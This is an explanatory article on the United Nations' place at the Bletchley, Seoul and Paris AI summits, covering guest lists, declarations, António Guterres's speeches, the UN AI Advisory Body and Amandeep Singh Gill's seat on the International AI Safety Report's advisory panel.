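# How the United Nations was represented at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

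## How did the United Nations come to take part in the AI summits?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence hosted by national governments. The first three took place at Bletchley Park in England (1–2 November 2023), in Seoul (21–22 May 2024) and in Paris (10–11 February 2025). They brought ministers and heads of government together with AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. The United Nations attended each as a guest of the host government.

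The summit series has no charter or membership, and each host government chooses the title, agenda and guests. The UK called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and limited it mostly to "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It was small, with about 150 representatives over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). South Korea ran the second summit with the UK as co-host. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. France, with India as co-chair, then held the much larger AI Action Summit, which had participants from over 100 countries. India hosted a fourth summit in February 2026.

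Each of the three summits produced a declaration, a political text that creates no legal obligation. The first, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is typical. In it, the participating countries "affirm" that AI should be safe and "resolve" to work together on its risks. They set up no inspections or penalties, and their only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024.

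Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, explained the guest list in his closing speech, which the UK government published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He argued that a serious strategy had to begin with "engaging all the world's leading AI powers". This criterion selects countries by their importance in AI, whereas the UN's principle of universal membership gives every member state a seat whether or not it has an AI industry.

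### What kind of guest the UN was

The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the host, which makes 28 of the UN's 193 members. It also includes seven multilateral organisations, three of them from the UN family: the United Nations itself, UNESCO (the agency for education, science and culture) and the International Telecommunication Union (which runs the yearly AI for Good conference). It makes sense to list UNESCO and the Telecommunication Union separately, because they have their own heads, budgets and governing bodies. "United Nations" on such a list means, in practice, the Secretary-General and his staff.

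The list of participants for Seoul, six months later, was shorter. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, including the two hosts, all of which had attended Bletchley. Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria were no longer listed, which left Rwanda as the only African government and none from Latin America. The only multilateral organisations still listed were the European Commission, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the United Nations. UNESCO and the Telecommunication Union dropped off, but so did the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. The UN itself kept its place while the whole meeting shrank, so it would be a mistake to read the change as a demotion of the UN. The lists also don't record who turned down an invitation.

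The UN was invited to the Bletchley summit but was not a party to what the summit agreed. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union, which includes neither the UN nor its two agencies on the guest list. A note below defines "countries" to include international organisations acting within their legislative or executive powers. This covers the EU, which makes law for its members, but the UN's staff have no such power over AI, so it is hard to see how the note could have covered them. Guterres could therefore speak at the summit and praise or criticise the text, but he was not part of the "we" who affirm and resolve in it. The UN took on no commitments at Bletchley, and the declaration did not need its consent.

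For governments too, attending the summit was separate from signing the declaration. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the declaration until October 2024. Chile is named in the declaration, although it was not on the guest list, which was last updated the day before the summit opened.

On the last day, a smaller group also agreed on a second, narrower text, a plan for governments to help test new AI models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither China nor the UN is on the list. On this subject, at least, the host gave companies a role in the agreement that it did not give the UN.

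### The Secretary-General and his tech envoy

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has been Secretary-General since January 2017. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer, and he owes the job to governments. According to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, member states nominate the candidates. The 15-member Security Council then recommends one of them to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. Any of the Council's five permanent members can block a candidate, and two of the five, the UK and France, hosted AI summits. The current search for a successor shows this dependence on governments. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a replacement by 4 December, when ABC News published *UN still hasn't agreed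 on its next secretary-general* (2026).

The Secretary-General can use his office to convene experts, publish proposals and address governments willing to listen, but he cannot bind states to rules on AI or found a new agency. He also had no common position of the member states to present at Bletchley, because the General Assembly did not adopt its first general resolution on AI until the following March.

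The Secretary-General relies on Amandeep Singh Gill for technology, having appointed him Envoy on Technology, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General, in June 2022. The World Economic Forum's profile *Amandeep Singh Gill* describes the envoy as leading the Secretary-General's technology initiatives, coordinating UN agencies and dealing with outside partners. Gill's title changed to Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, between the Seoul and Paris summits, according to ICEGOV's conference biography *Amandeep Singh* (2025).

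Gill came to the job from arms control. He joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. According to Initiatives of Change in *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he headed the foreign ministry's disarmament division from 2013 to 2016 and helped set up a national task force on AI in 2017. He was also India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms treaties. In *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*, the United Nations credited him with helping governments reach consensus recommendations on AI in lethal autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. He then ran the staff of a UN panel on digital cooperation. He must have been familiar with the format of the AI summits, because he has written a history of the Nuclear Security Summits, a series the United States began in 2010 that also met by invitation and outside the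 UN.

### The Security Council debate of July 2023

The UK convened the Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, before it brought the UN to Bletchley. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) used the debate to set out what he wanted.

He granted that governing AI would be hard. Powerful models were already in public hands; unlike nuclear material, the tools could cross borders and leave very little trace; and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. From this he drew the conclusion that separate national initiatives would not do and that the problem needed "a universal approach", for which he called the UN "the ideal place". (The step from "global problem" to "UN" is the contestable one. A British official could have accepted everything before it and still preferred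 a room with 28 governments in it.)

Guterres's main proposal was a new UN entity for AI, an idea he credited to "some Member States" and welcomed. He offered three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards for aviation; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific research and has no authority over anybody. He did not choose between them, but he said the entity should "establish and administer" whatever monitoring and governance mechanisms states agreed on, which goes well beyond assessing research.

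He also wanted states to finish negotiations by 2026 on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, and to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. The Bletchley summit hardly addressed these issues. According to the host, military AI was not the main subject on either day.

Governments would decide whether to adopt any of this, and Guterres acknowledged it, saying he hoped they would "debate these options and decide". He could convene an advisory board himself, and he announced that he was doing so. The board would report on the options for global governance of AI by the end of the year.

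### The Advisory Body

The United Nations' call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Guterres first proposed such a board in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation. ChatGPT had not yet been released. The call closed on 31 August 2023, four days before the UK published the objectives of its summit. There were more than 1,800 candidates from 128 countries, according to the United Nations' slides *Governing AI for Humanity*.

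Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in New York on 26 October 2023, six days before Bletchley opened. The same day, in the speech that framed the summit, Sunak proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, which led to the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations' announcement, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023), lists building "a global scientific consensus on risks and challenges" as the Advisory Body's first task. The UN and the UK had therefore each put forward a group of experts to tell governments what the dangers of AI were. The Advisory Body had the wider remit, which also included helping to put AI to work for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and strengthening international cooperation on governing AI.

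Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, co-chaired the Advisory Body. Some accounts say it had 38 members and others say 39. The United Nations' own list, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, confirms the total of 39, made up of the two co-chairs and 37 others, including Gill. The lower figure comes from the Body's terms of reference, which provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary" and are annexed to its interim report of December 2023, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. Gill is very probably that secretary, because his office ran the secretariat and he is the only person without a country in the launch-day list, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

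The other 38 members came from 33 countries. Fourteen of those countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Egypt, Senegal, South Africa and Mexico, had no government on the Bletchley guest list. This is the clearest difference between the two gatherings, though counting by nationality somewhat overstates the Body's breadth. Its membership list places Manyika, of Google, under Zimbabwe and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, under Albania. Microsoft, Sony and Hugging Face each had someone on the Body too, and all five companies were on the Bletchley guest list.

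More important, the Advisory Body's members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their countries, even those who held office at home, such as the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Having a national on the Body therefore did not commit a government to what the Body wrote or give that government a vote. Any claim the UN could make to universality at Bletchley rested on its 193 member states and its plans for them, rather than on a panel of experts whom Guterres had selected.

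The advisory body's terms of reference asked for a first report analysing the options by 31 December 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024, which might include detailed recommendations for a new international agency. In his *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres linked the body's work to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states were to negotiate for September 2024.

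He also promised that the group would work independently, but its funding proposal, the United Nations' *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave Gill's office the right to clear all communications about the group's work unless the parties agreed otherwise in writing. Voluntary donors funded the group. This proposal was for $357,581, mostly for travel.

Under its terms of reference, the Body was to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect national prerogatives. But the funding proposal, whose first allotment dates from two weeks after Bletchley, aimed to "cement" the Body's role as "a key global convenor on AI governance". The proposal lists the G7, the EU, the African Union and the World Economic Forum among the initiatives to bring together. The list leaves out the AI summits, but it ends in "etc", so the omission does not prove much.

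The Advisory Body's members held their first meeting by video on 27 October and met in person in New York in December. When Guterres travelled to Bletchley, the body had 39 members and two deadlines but had not yet recommended anything.

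## What did Guterres say at Bletchley Park, and how did the hosts answer?

Guterres missed the first day of the summit. He flew in from Kathmandu and reached London late on 1 November 2023, after governments had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's text of the declaration names the UN only once, in the phrase "United Nations Sustainable Development Goals".

The second day was smaller. The UK government said in the programme that Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met other ministers in parallel. China, which had joined the declaration the day before, did not attend. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023) reported that the UK described the countries attending as a small group "with shared values". This was an odd setting for Guterres, since China is one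 of the UN's 193 member states.

### The meetings and the two sessions

The United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November* lists meetings with Sunak, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, the German vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen. Guterres saw the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, later in the afternoon. Going by the time stamps with UN Photo's *Secretary-General Meets with Vice-Chancellor of Germany* (2023), he met Sunak just after ten, Habeck at about 10.40 and von der Leyen at about 11.15. Harris arrived shortly before noon.

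Much of this diplomacy had little to do with AI, judging by the published accounts. The war in Gaza was not yet four weeks old. Harris and Guterres discussed aid to Gaza, the war in Ukraine and a security mission for Haiti, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Secretary General* (2023). They talked for about 20 minutes between the two summit sessions, and a US official called the meeting a "priority" for Harris, according to Green's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (2023).

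The UN's account of the meeting with Sunak also mentions only the Middle East and Ukraine. The UK government's account, *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), puts AI first and the two wars after it. Both may be accurate, since neither is a transcript. The British were promoting a summit and had good reason to show the Secretary-General supporting it.

Two sessions for leaders followed. *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023) gives their titles as "AI safety priorities for 2024 and beyond" and "Concrete steps to make frontier AI safe". The UN describes the sessions Guterres joined in almost the same words, so he seems to have attended both. The first was for governments and international bodies. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) lists the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with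 Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Academics, civil society groups and the heads of AI companies joined for the second.

### The speech

It is uncertain how much of his statement Guterres read aloud, because reporters could not stay for the sessions and the United Nations says only that he made his remarks "on the occasion of the summit". He may also have added a comparison that is not in the text the UN released. Kinnard quotes him as saying that AI, compared with the Nazi threat that Bletchley's codebreakers had worked against, was "more insidious – but could be just as dangerous".

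Guterres began his *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the speed of AI and the "wide and growing" gap between the technology and its governance. He said the risks were new and needed new solutions, but "they do not demand new principles". He said the principles should come from the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Both are UN texts that long predate AI, so in his view governments did not have to negotiate a new ethics for it, because the UN already had the foundations. The Bletchley Declaration mentions protecting human rights but names neither text.

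He then set out three areas for action, starting with present threats. He said powerful models had come out in the past year "with little consideration for the safety and security of users", a blunt criticism given that the companies that had released them were at the summit. Each release, he said, made it more likely that criminals or terrorists would misuse the technology, that it would undermine security or the integrity of information, that people would lose control of it, or that it would develop in unintended ways. His text has one line on loss of control, which was one of the summit's main subjects.

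The second area was long-term harm. Guterres's examples included disrupted job markets, biased algorithms that wear away cultural diversity, new AI-enabled weapons, the malicious combination of AI with biotechnology, and the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation. He also warned that concentrating AI in a few countries and companies could raise geopolitical tensions. He noted that most advanced AI chips came from "one of the most geopolitically sensitive places on earth", presumably meaning Taiwan.

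Inequality came third, and he described it as "a reality" rather than a risk. He cited a recent report in which no African country made the top 50 for AI preparedness and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring countries were African. UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe, attributes the ranking to the consultancy Oxford Insights in *Secretary-General*. The figures match the consultancy's Government AI Readiness Index for 2022, in which Mauritius, the best-placed African country, came 57th, according to Benjamindada's *African countries rank lowest on the AI readiness index globally*. The index scores governments on their readiness to use AI in public services, so it is only a rough guide to who has access to the technology. Sub-Saharan Africa has not caught up since. Its highest-placed country in the 2025 edition was Kenya, at 65th of 188, according to Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria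 ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index*.

Guterres said that "every country and every community must have access to AI", along with the data and digital infrastructure it needs. This was a much larger request than anything on the summit's frontier safety agenda, though the UK and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

In his statement, Guterres asked for "frameworks" and "global oversight" but did not repeat his July calls for a UN agency for AI and a 2026 deadline for banning autonomous weapons. He left the choice of institution to the Advisory Body, whose first task would be to examine models of technology governance that had worked. He also did not mention the Bletchley Declaration or the further summits that South Korea and France had agreed to host.

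Some coverage made the speech sound harsher than it was. UN News ran the headline *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023), but that claim isn't in the text of his speech. He warned that without global oversight there was "a real risk of incoherence and gaps".

### What he claimed for the Advisory Body

Guterres said the world needed "a sustained, structured conversation" about AI and that the UN was a "universal platform" for it. His main evidence was the week-old Advisory Body.

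Guterres called the body "truly universal, with representation from all parts of the world". Here "universal" means that its members came from different regions, not that every state had a seat. He added that universality meant that "one country or group of countries cannot dominate". This was true of governments, since they had no vote on the body, but it did not address companies. James Manyika, the co-chair from Google, was at Bletchley on the same day, and Green lists him among the technology leaders in the group photograph.

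Guterres also said that the body would be "at the centre of a global network of science-based action" by governments, companies and civil society. This was an ambition, since no government had agreed to give the body that role. It would consider how to coordinate with existing efforts, and he named the EU's work and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which had just produced a code of conduct for AI developers. He did not name the AI summits, but he said that the scientific report proposed by the UK, which was the Bletchley summit's main product, could "play an important role in informing its work".

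The body's recommendations would feed into the Global Digital Compact, which heads of state were to adopt at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Guterres said the work would embed AI governance in intergovernmental processes and "an established global Summit", referring to the UN's own summit. The Summit of the Future was still ten months away and had never met before, so by "established" he probably meant that it already had the backing of the UN's member states, whereas the British prime minister had called the Bletchley summit himself.

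### What the UK said in return

According to the UK government, Sunak told Guterres that he welcomed the Advisory Body and looked forward to its recommendations the next year. He expected the discussions at Bletchley and the new scientific report to inform those recommendations.

Sunak (2023) had proposed the report a week earlier in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, naming the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his inspiration. He repeated the comparison in his closing speech at Bletchley, published by the UK government, and added that every country had committed to nominate experts "with the support of the UN Secretary General". In his published statement, Guterres said only that the report could play an important role, though he may have said more in private.

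The comparison holds for the two projects' purpose, which was to give governments an agreed account of the science, but not for who runs them. Two UN organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the climate panel in 1988, and its membership is open to all their member states. The UK commissioned the AI report, chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it and promised to supply the secretariat, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Experts nominated by governments would only advise the writers.

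The wording on who could nominate those experts had also narrowed. Sunak had spoken of "the countries and organisations attending". The founding statement mentions only countries that attended and "other partner countries", which on a plain reading left the UN without a seat. (Gill later joined the panel all the same.)

This report, which became the International AI Safety Report, had a narrower remit than the Advisory Body. It would summarise existing research on frontier AI and make no policy recommendations, so the UK could reasonably present the two as complementary. The UK government wrote that the report's analysis "will inform the activity" of the Advisory Body. Bengio also linked the report to the UN through his seat on its Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group. The report was due before the next summit, about six months away, but Guterres had promised the Advisory Body's first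 recommendations by the end of 2023, so the report could inform only the final ones.

The fullest British account of the UN's place is in the Chair's Summary, which the UK government issued in its own name as host. It reports that participants "welcomed the potential role of the UN AI Advisory Body", particularly its diverse and expert membership. "Potential" was a fair word for such a new body. But the summary also lists the body among possible partners for the scientific report, alongside the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD. Elsewhere it affirms that those two organisations, to which the UK belonged, have a "vital role" in providing evidence and policy guidance.

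The UK government responded more favourably to UNESCO. It recorded that countries recognised the important role of UN bodies and activities, and singled out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as having "the broadest current international applicability". This is the closest the hosts came to endorsing Guterres's argument, since the recommendation has that breadth only because nearly every country belongs to UNESCO.

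The UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quotes eight other governments, the European Commission, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in support of the summit. It does not quote Guterres or mention the Advisory Body, and it mentions the UN only in descriptions of Bengio's career.

### The decisions made without the UN

The first day had included a roundtable on what the international community should do about AI. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, chaired it. The summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists three priorities for the next twelve months: a shared understanding of frontier AI, a coordinated approach to safety research and testing, and partnerships to spread the benefits. It says governments could pursue them "in a range of multilateral fora" but does not name the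 UN.

No UN official chaired any of the day's eight roundtables, although two chairs, Yi Zeng and Marietje Schaake, were members of the Advisory Body. British ministers chaired all the roundtables reported from the second day. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's companion set of summaries, records that one of these roundtables advised countries to draw on the Global Partnership on AI and "the work within multilateral organisations".

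The clearest case is the testing agreement, under which participants planned to have models tested before and after release for dangers to national security and public safety. Governments would share the results with other countries where they could do so safely. This dealt directly with the first problem in Guterres's speech, the release of powerful models with too little thought for safety. He appears to have attended the session at which, according to The National, leaders were to discuss the plan. Yet the UK government's statement of what they agreed names Canada, the UK and every government or body the newspaper listed for that session except the UN.

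There may be practical reasons why the UN was given no role in testing. Testing models takes technical staff, access to the companies and some legal authority over them, and the UN had none of these. The statement was also about governments working with companies in their own countries. But participants could have given the UN a smaller part, such as receiving the results or helping poorer countries build testing capacity. They kept the job of helping poorer countries for themselves, promising to support "developing country partners" as appropriate. Sunak called the parties "like-minded governments", which hardly describes the UN, since its members include China and Russia.

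Guterres and the UK government both expected the British-commissioned report to inform the Advisory Body, but they differed on what would happen next. Guterres expected the body's conclusions to go to a summit of all UN member states, and he placed the body at the centre of the world's efforts on AI. The UK government expected the report to "support future AI Safety Summits", and treated the Advisory Body as one promising initiative among several. Nothing the UK published at Bletchley committed it to putting the body's recommendations before the next summit.

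## Who represented the United Nations at Seoul and Paris, and what did Amandeep Singh Gill do?

Guterres himself presented the Advisory Body's recommendations by video to leaders at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and he spoke in person at the Paris summit in February 2025. Gill sat on the panel that advised the International AI Safety Report, which was prepared for both summits, but the public record does not show whether he attended either one.

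### Guterres's requests at Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video call on 21 May 2024. Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* gives the time as 8.30 to 10 pm in Korea, early morning in New York. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS.

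Guterres seems to have spoken live. His spokesman told reporters that he had addressed the summit "via video conference", according to the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 21 May 2024* (2024), and did not call it a recorded message. A United Nations press release describes him as speaking "in Seoul and online", which probably refers to the summit's mixed format rather than his location. Someone could have played a recording during the call, so this isn't certain.

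The speech runs to a little over 400 words in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's remarks to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Guterres complained that AI systems were still going into use "with little oversight or accountability". He warned against a future in which the power of AI was controlled by a few people or, worse, by "opaque algorithms beyond human understanding".

At Bletchley he had left the choice of institutions to the Advisory Body. The Body had since published its interim report, and he now made four requests, which he credited to the Body. He asked for an international scientific panel on AI to give policymakers "universal, undisputed, up-to-date knowledge", and a regular dialogue to connect the governance efforts of countries, regions and industry. He also asked for common ethics and standards, which he said mattered especially to startups in developing countries, and "global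 financial commitments" to help developing countries take part in governing AI and build capacity, above all computing power. He welcomed the Body's suggestion of a UN AI Office, "a light structure" to coordinate the rest.

The Seoul list fell well short of the monitoring body he had proposed to the Security Council in July 2023, and it included no inspections. He named lethal autonomous weapons as a risk but did not repeat his call for a ban.

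He also passed over the scientific report that the summits already had. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out to mark the opening of the Seoul summit, according to CSIS, and his own envoy was advising on it. Guterres asked the leaders to back a scientific panel without mentioning that report or explaining how the panel would differ from it. (The word "universal" may have been his explanation.)

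He ended with the work of the UN's member states. The General Assembly had recently adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States initiated. It was discussing a second, on helping countries build AI capacity, proposed by China, which the session's hosts had not invited. He urged everyone to support these efforts and the Global Digital Compact.

### The Seoul texts

Ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' text, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In it, they aimed to strengthen cooperation by engaging with initiatives at "the UN and its bodies", the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. They welcomed the General Assembly's resolution and the talks on the Global Digital Compact, and looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report.

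This was a clear advance on the Bletchley Declaration, but the leaders looked forward to a report without taking a position on the panel, the UN office or the financial commitments that Guterres had just requested. They also described the summits as "a high-level forum to advance discussion on AI governance". That is close to the regular dialogue he had asked for, except that governments would continue to host it by invitation.

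In an annex, the leaders set out an ambition to develop a new international network "among key partners" for the science of AI safety, with help from the safety institutes that some of them had created to study and test models. The annex does not mention the UN, and the testing agreement at Bletchley had also left it out.

A larger group, 27 countries and the EU, adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it in full. The statement refers to the UN only twice, citing the Sustainable Development Goals and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. It mentions neither the Advisory Body nor the Global Digital Compact. The ministers' text was more technical than the leaders' and dealt at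 length with how to decide when a model's risks become severe, which may fully explain the omissions.

All but one of the 20 governments on the summit's guest list adopted the statement; the exception was China. Eight governments that were not on the list also adopted it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The UN was on the list but adopted neither text.

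### Guterres in Paris

Guterres arrived in Paris on Monday 10 February 2025 and went to a working dinner hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February*. On Tuesday he had breakfast with the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and they discussed the summit and several wars. That morning he spoke at the Grand Palais, the museum where the leaders were meeting.

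Guterres gave the first part of the speech in French, so the line most often quoted from it, that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few", is the UN's translation. *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit* gives the French as "une poignée de personnes", a handful of people. The UN's account of the trip has "a few companies", which is narrower than what he said. In the next sentence of the speech, he criticised countries as well as companies for racing ahead while most developing nations were "left out in the cold".

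In Seoul he had worried both about a few people controlling AI and about algorithms beyond human understanding. In Paris he raised only the first worry, and his speech did not include the word "safety". He spent more time on inequality, training and the electricity that AI uses, which suited a summit that France had built around themes such as AI in the public interest and the future of work.

His position was also stronger. In September 2024, member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, which he could call "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI". In it they had agreed to two of the things he had requested at Seoul, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Neither existed yet, and he said of the panel, "I urge everyone to support its creation without delay."

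He said the Global Dialogue would ensure that "all countries have a voice in shaping the future of AI". He presented the UN as complementing the OECD's AI principles, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the work of several regional bodies. He did not include the AI summits in this list, but said separately that he was "confident that discussions at this Summit will help enrich this Dialogue". This was courteous to the host, but it treated the summit as a contributor to a UN forum that had not yet met. He did not say how the summit's discussions would reach the Dialogue.

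Instead of asking again for "global financial commitments", he promised a report on "innovative voluntary financing models", and he welcomed the launch in Paris of Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest. He still wanted the global network to build AI capacity that the Advisory Body had proposed, but he no longer mentioned a UN AI Office. Gill had meanwhile moved to a new UN office on 1 January, according to CAIDP's *2025 AI Policy Leaders* (2025), a set of profiles from an American policy group. That office covers digital technology in general.

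Paul Meyer, a Canadian ambassador turned academic, was unimpressed by the panel and the dialogue that Guterres was promoting. In *The Paris AI Summit* (Meyer, 2025), he wrote that they resembled a government's decision to appoint a royal commission to study a problem. He allowed that they kept alive "a shaky consensus" that the world had to do something about governing AI. The comparison is fair to the panel, whose job is to study. The Compact had at least got governments to agree on who should do the studying, which no summit had managed for all 193 member states.

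### The Paris statement

The signatories in Paris gave Guterres much of what he had asked for. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they acknowledged the General Assembly's resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. They also "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The main declarations at Bletchley and Seoul had contained no support for creating any new UN body.

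They gave no date for either institution, so they did not take up his call to move "without delay". They also wanted governments to align their efforts on AI governance, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication".

The statement's signatories listed two events run by UN agencies among the next "milestones": a forum on AI ethics that UNESCO was to hold with Thailand, and the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. The list doesn't establish who came to Paris from either agency.

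Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. (Meyer's figure of 60 states counts the two organisations.) All the countries except the Vatican are UN members, so 57 of the UN's 193 members signed, including China, India and seven African countries. France also let the staff of international organisations sign, since the African Union Commission is such a body, much as Guterres's office is. But the UN is not on the list. It would have been odd for the UN's staff to "reaffirm" a commitment that its member states had made, though nobody seems to have given that as the reason.

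The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration. Meyer quotes a British government spokesman who said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions of national security. Meyer suspected that the British also wanted to stay close to Washington. He attributed the American refusal to the Trump administration's hostility to regulating AI. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

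Neither explanation mentions the UN. The British complaint might have extended to the UN passages, because the panel and the dialogue were the text's most specific proposals on global governance, but the spokesman did not say so. Nine months earlier, both countries had joined the Seoul Declaration, which welcomed the Global Digital Compact talks, but both had changed government since then.

Even governments willing to discuss AI governance found it hard to agree. France and India ran a working group on the subject for seven months before the summit, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. According to Meyer, the group admitted that its exchanges on making different countries' standards and policies work together remained "inconclusive". Guterres said this was one of the things the Global Dialogue, which would include 193 states,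 could help with. Meyer does not name the six organisations, so it is unclear whether the UN took part in the group.

### Gill's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel

Gill's clearest connection to the summits dates from 1 February 2024, between Bletchley and Seoul, when the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced a 32-person Expert Advisory Panel and named him as an example of its members. The UK had therefore added a seat for the UN since Bletchley, and the OECD later got one too.

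The panel's role was to advise the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, on its content. The UK government said the members would be "engaging regularly throughout the development of the report" to build a broad consensus. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, last updated in July 2025, they would also share and promote the findings "in their own countries". Gill could therefore tell Bengio what he thought was missing or wrong and, since he represented the UN rather than a country, bring the finished report to the attention of people at the UN.

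Gill could not decide what went into the report. The published description gives the panel no vote or veto, and the UN held one of 33 seats, on the same footing as Chile or Rwanda. When the UK announced the panel, Bengio said that countries which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", which overstated the panel's advisory role. The report also made no policy recommendations, so Gill could not use his seat to add the UN's proposals for new institutions.

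Gill had an official role in preparing the scientific evidence for both summits, but neither of the UK's documents records what advice he gave, and no passage of the report can be traced to him. At Seoul, the ministers noted the report's interim version and looked forward to the final one. The first full version appeared in January 2025, shortly before Paris. The signatories of the Paris statement did not mention it, but they did commit themselves to the UN's planned Scientific Panel.

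Gill and Yi Zeng, China's nominee to Bengio's panel, both sat on the Advisory Body. The UK had said the report would inform the Body's work, and it could do so through at least these two people.

### Was Gill in Seoul or Paris?

The UN was represented at the ministers' session in Seoul on 22 May 2024. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the UN among the main participants, and Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* reports a UN delegation, but neither names any of the UN's representatives. The UK government's list of participants includes only governments and organisations.

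The summit programme comes closest to identifying the UN's representative at the ministers' session, but does not name that person. In it, the UK government described the session as including representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN "who are participating in the International AI Safety Report". Gill was the UN's participant in that report, but the countries did not necessarily send their panel members to the session. Japan's nominee to the panel was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, while the Japanese ministry recorded the attendance of Nishida, a parliamentary vice-minister.

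South Korea held a second event in Seoul that day, the AI Global Forum, which was open to a wider range of people. In *Opening Remarks* (2024), Cho Tae-yul, then South Korea's foreign minister, described its aim as "a multi-stakeholder platform" for a more inclusive discussion. He mentioned the UN as one of several organisations in which his country was active. Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* lists the keynote speakers as Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, and Marc Raibert, the founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics. The newspaper's *Global AI Experts Unite* covers a session on digital rights, with speakers from the Korean and Polish governments, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. Neither report mentions Gill, but they cover only part of the day.

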